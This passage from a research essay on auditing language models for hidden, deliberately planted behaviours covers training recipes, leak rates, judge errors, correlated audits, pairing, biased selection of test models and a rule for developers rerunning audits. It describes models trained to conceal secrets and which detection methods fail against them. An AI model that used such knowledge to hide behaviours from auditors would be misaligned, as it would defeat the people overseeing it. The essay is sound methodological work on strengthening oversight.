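An experiment can test the recipe view only if it includes several recipes. The *Lottery* already gives some reason to expect the ranking to change with the recipe. Mixing unrelated data into the training of distilled models lowered the activation oracle's accuracy by an average of 17.4 points if the teacher had learned from transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points if the teacher had learned from documents. The *Lottery* advises benchmark developers to use many recipes and to give little weight to the result on any single model. It recommends models distilled from a teacher fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation as a difficult case that is inexpensive to make.

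The experiments should also vary access to a reference model. On the *Lottery*'s Italian-food models, the oracle's accuracy differed greatly between recipes when it could compare activations with the original model's, but hardly at all when it couldn't. A ranking that depends on having a clean original is of little use for auditing a commercial model that has none.

Behaviours that nobody planted, such as political censorship, belong in a separate part of the experiment because researchers can't set their leak rates or give them matched decoys, as the crossed design requires. Researchers can still use them to test whether the method that does best in the crossed design also does best on unplanted behaviours. User persona sampling, for example, did best on planted secrets but failed on censored models.

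### How many samples and audits

The calculations here are illustrative, and they use assumed correlations where no one has published a measurement.

To show with 95% confidence that a model leaks in fewer than 0.1% of samples, researchers need about 3,000 independent samples with no leak. If they find one leak, they need about 4,700 samples in all. A model's leak rate has to be well below 0.1% to pass this test reliably. A model that leaks in 0.05% of samples would produce 3,000 samples without a leak only 22% of the time.

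Mistakes by the judge also matter. If an automated judge notices only half of all leaks, 3,000 clean samples show only that the rate is below 0.2%. The judge may also flag harmless answers. If it does so 0.02% of the time, which is roughly how often the *Lottery*'s judge flagged unmodified models, a model that never leaks has about a 45% chance of being flagged at least once across 3,000 samples, so people would have to check each flag by hand.

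Comparing two methods takes more audits. If one method succeeds in 50% of audits and the other in 35%, researchers need about 170 independent audits with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *D* measures how much the gap between the methods changes. Detecting a 15-point change takes about twice as many audits in each of the four combinations, because *D* combines the chance variation in four success rates instead of two.

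Repeated audits of one model aren't independent. If a method finds a model's secret once, it will probably find it again. With *m* models, *k* audits of each and a correlation *ρ* between audits of the same model, the audits are worth

*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. AuditBench's 56 models and 16 runs give 896 audits with each tool. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 105.

| Models | Audits of each | Total audits | Worth in independent audits |
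|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 105 |
| 56 | 32 | 1,792 | 109 |
| 112 | 8 | 896 | 199 |
| 224 | 4 | 896 | 358 |

Doubling the number of runs per model adds almost no information, but spreading the same 896 audits over twice as many models nearly doubles the information they give. A correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same model is plausible for AuditBench, where plain chat nearly always found some behaviours and almost never found others. If Roger is right that most methods score close to 0% or 100% on any given model, the correlation is nearer to 1, and the 896 audits give little more information than 56 independent ones.

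Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the same limit for ordinary tests, where the questions correspond to the models here. In his example, question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score, asking four times removes half, and no number of repeats removes more than two thirds. On one reading test, he also found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for some questions sharing a passage. With *ρ* at 0.5, the corresponding factor for AuditBench is 2.9.

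Even a count of models can exaggerate how much evidence there is. AuditBench's 56 models share 14 behaviours, with four models for each, and a behaviour that is easy to find in one model may be easy to find in the other three. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models three times each, which at the same assumed correlation would provide as much evidence as about 245 independent audits. But those models had only three biases between them, so the audits provide much less evidence than that about biases in general.

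### Pairing

Researchers can run many fewer audits if they test both methods on the same models and compare the scores model by model. Some models are hard for both methods, and pairing the scores removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If the two methods' average scores on each model are equally variable and have a correlation of *r*, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction *r*. Miller recommends pairing whenever practical. He gives the reduction as a third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.

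At that correlation, AuditBench's 105 independent audits would be as informative as about 210 unpaired ones, more than the 170 needed to tell 50% from 35%. A correlation of about 0.4 would be just enough. Pairing helps less when the methods succeed on different models. Access to Petri's test conversations made AuditBench's agent more likely to find the habit of deferring to users, but lowered its successes on animal welfare from 60 of 64 audits to 37. The results of two tools with such different strengths may have a correlation near zero, though the tools may also be worth using together.

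Trying many tools also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers compare 12 useless tools with plain chat at the 5% level, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is about 46%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, corrects for this across every comparison made, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. It uses Holm's method, which for 12 comparisons requires the strongest result to be significant at about the 0.4% level.

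### Choosing test models without choosing the winner

Anyone who wants harder test models will be tempted to train many and keep those that black-box methods fail on. That builds the conclusion into the test. Suppose researchers train 100 models, with these results:

| | White-box method succeeds | White-box method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box method succeeds | 40 | 20 |
| Black-box method fails | 20 | 20 |

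Each method finds 60 of the 100 secrets. If the researchers keep only the 40 models on which the black-box method failed, the white-box method scores 50% and the black-box method scores zero. If they keep only the models on which the white-box method failed, the scores are reversed, though neither method has changed. Running new audits on the chosen models would correct for failures caused by bad luck, but not for the choice of models.

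Researchers can have good reasons to exclude some models. The *Lottery* studied what white-box tools can read, so it made sense to leave the document-trained submarine models out of its main results. But the remaining models weren't a fair test of whether white-box or black-box methods are better.

The choice of questions can have the same effect. Casademunt and colleagues expect that abliteration would have been the best technique if they had chosen only questions that the censored models always refused. Abliteration is a white-box method that edits a model's weights to remove the direction associated with refusing. Their best prompting techniques need no access to the weights, so an equally defensible choice of questions could have changed which kind of method performed best.

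To avoid this, researchers should assign leak rates instead of selecting for them. They should decide at random which behaviours in each recipe receive the tighter training first, fix the checks for behaviour strength in advance, and report every model that passes. They should analyse each model according to the training it received, even if that training failed to stop its leaks, and measure the leak rate on a separate set of prompts that neither side uses in its audits.

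Models on which every known method fails are still useful for developing new methods, because any success on them is informative. If researchers gave white-box and black-box methods an equal chance to fail before choosing the models, neither starts with an advantage. But the success rate on these models doesn't estimate how often a method would work on models in general.

### What to rerun on each new generation of models

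A developer could repeat a smaller version of this experiment whenever it trains a new generation of models. It would plant the same set of behaviours using several recipes, with leaky versions, tight versions and decoys. It would then compare its best text-only audit with the same audit plus a white-box tool, on the same models and with the same total budget. The developer should base its next step on the results for the tight models, since those are the closest available stand-ins for a model that hides well.

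The developer should also run the current audit on the previous generation's test models, so that the same investigator agent audits both generations. Investigator agents improve along with the models they audit, and a stronger agent could offset better concealment and leave the success rate unchanged.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes safeguards for repeated measurements of this kind. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Here, the developer would run the text-only audit twice on the same model under two labels. Another is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. The paper it builds on also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the measurement should detect. If a white-box tool fails on a model it is known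 to read, it has probably broken on the new architecture, and its low score is not evidence about concealment.

The rule itself could look like this, with thresholds that are again only illustrative:

| Result on tight models | Change in practice |
|---|---|
| The text-only audit finds at least half of the planted behaviours, and no white-box tool shows a clear gain | None |
| A white-box tool adds more than 5 points under most recipes, without more false accusations of decoys | Use the tool in every audit |
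| The text-only audit finds fewer than half, and no white-box tool shows a clear gain | Stop treating a clean audit as good evidence of safety, and rely on other safeguards |

A gain is clear here if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. A tool that really adds 20 points would pass about 80% of the time with the equivalent of 170 independent audits on each side, because its gain is 15 points above the threshold. Showing that a tool adds less than 5 points takes far more audits, about 1,500 independent ones on each side if the true gain is zero. A developer that finds no clear gain will therefore usually have to leave open whether the tool is useless.

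The last row describes the situation with AuditBench's hardest models. A developer in that situation would have to rely more on measures that don't require a successful audit, such as searching the training data for the source of a behaviour and limiting what the model can do unsupervised.
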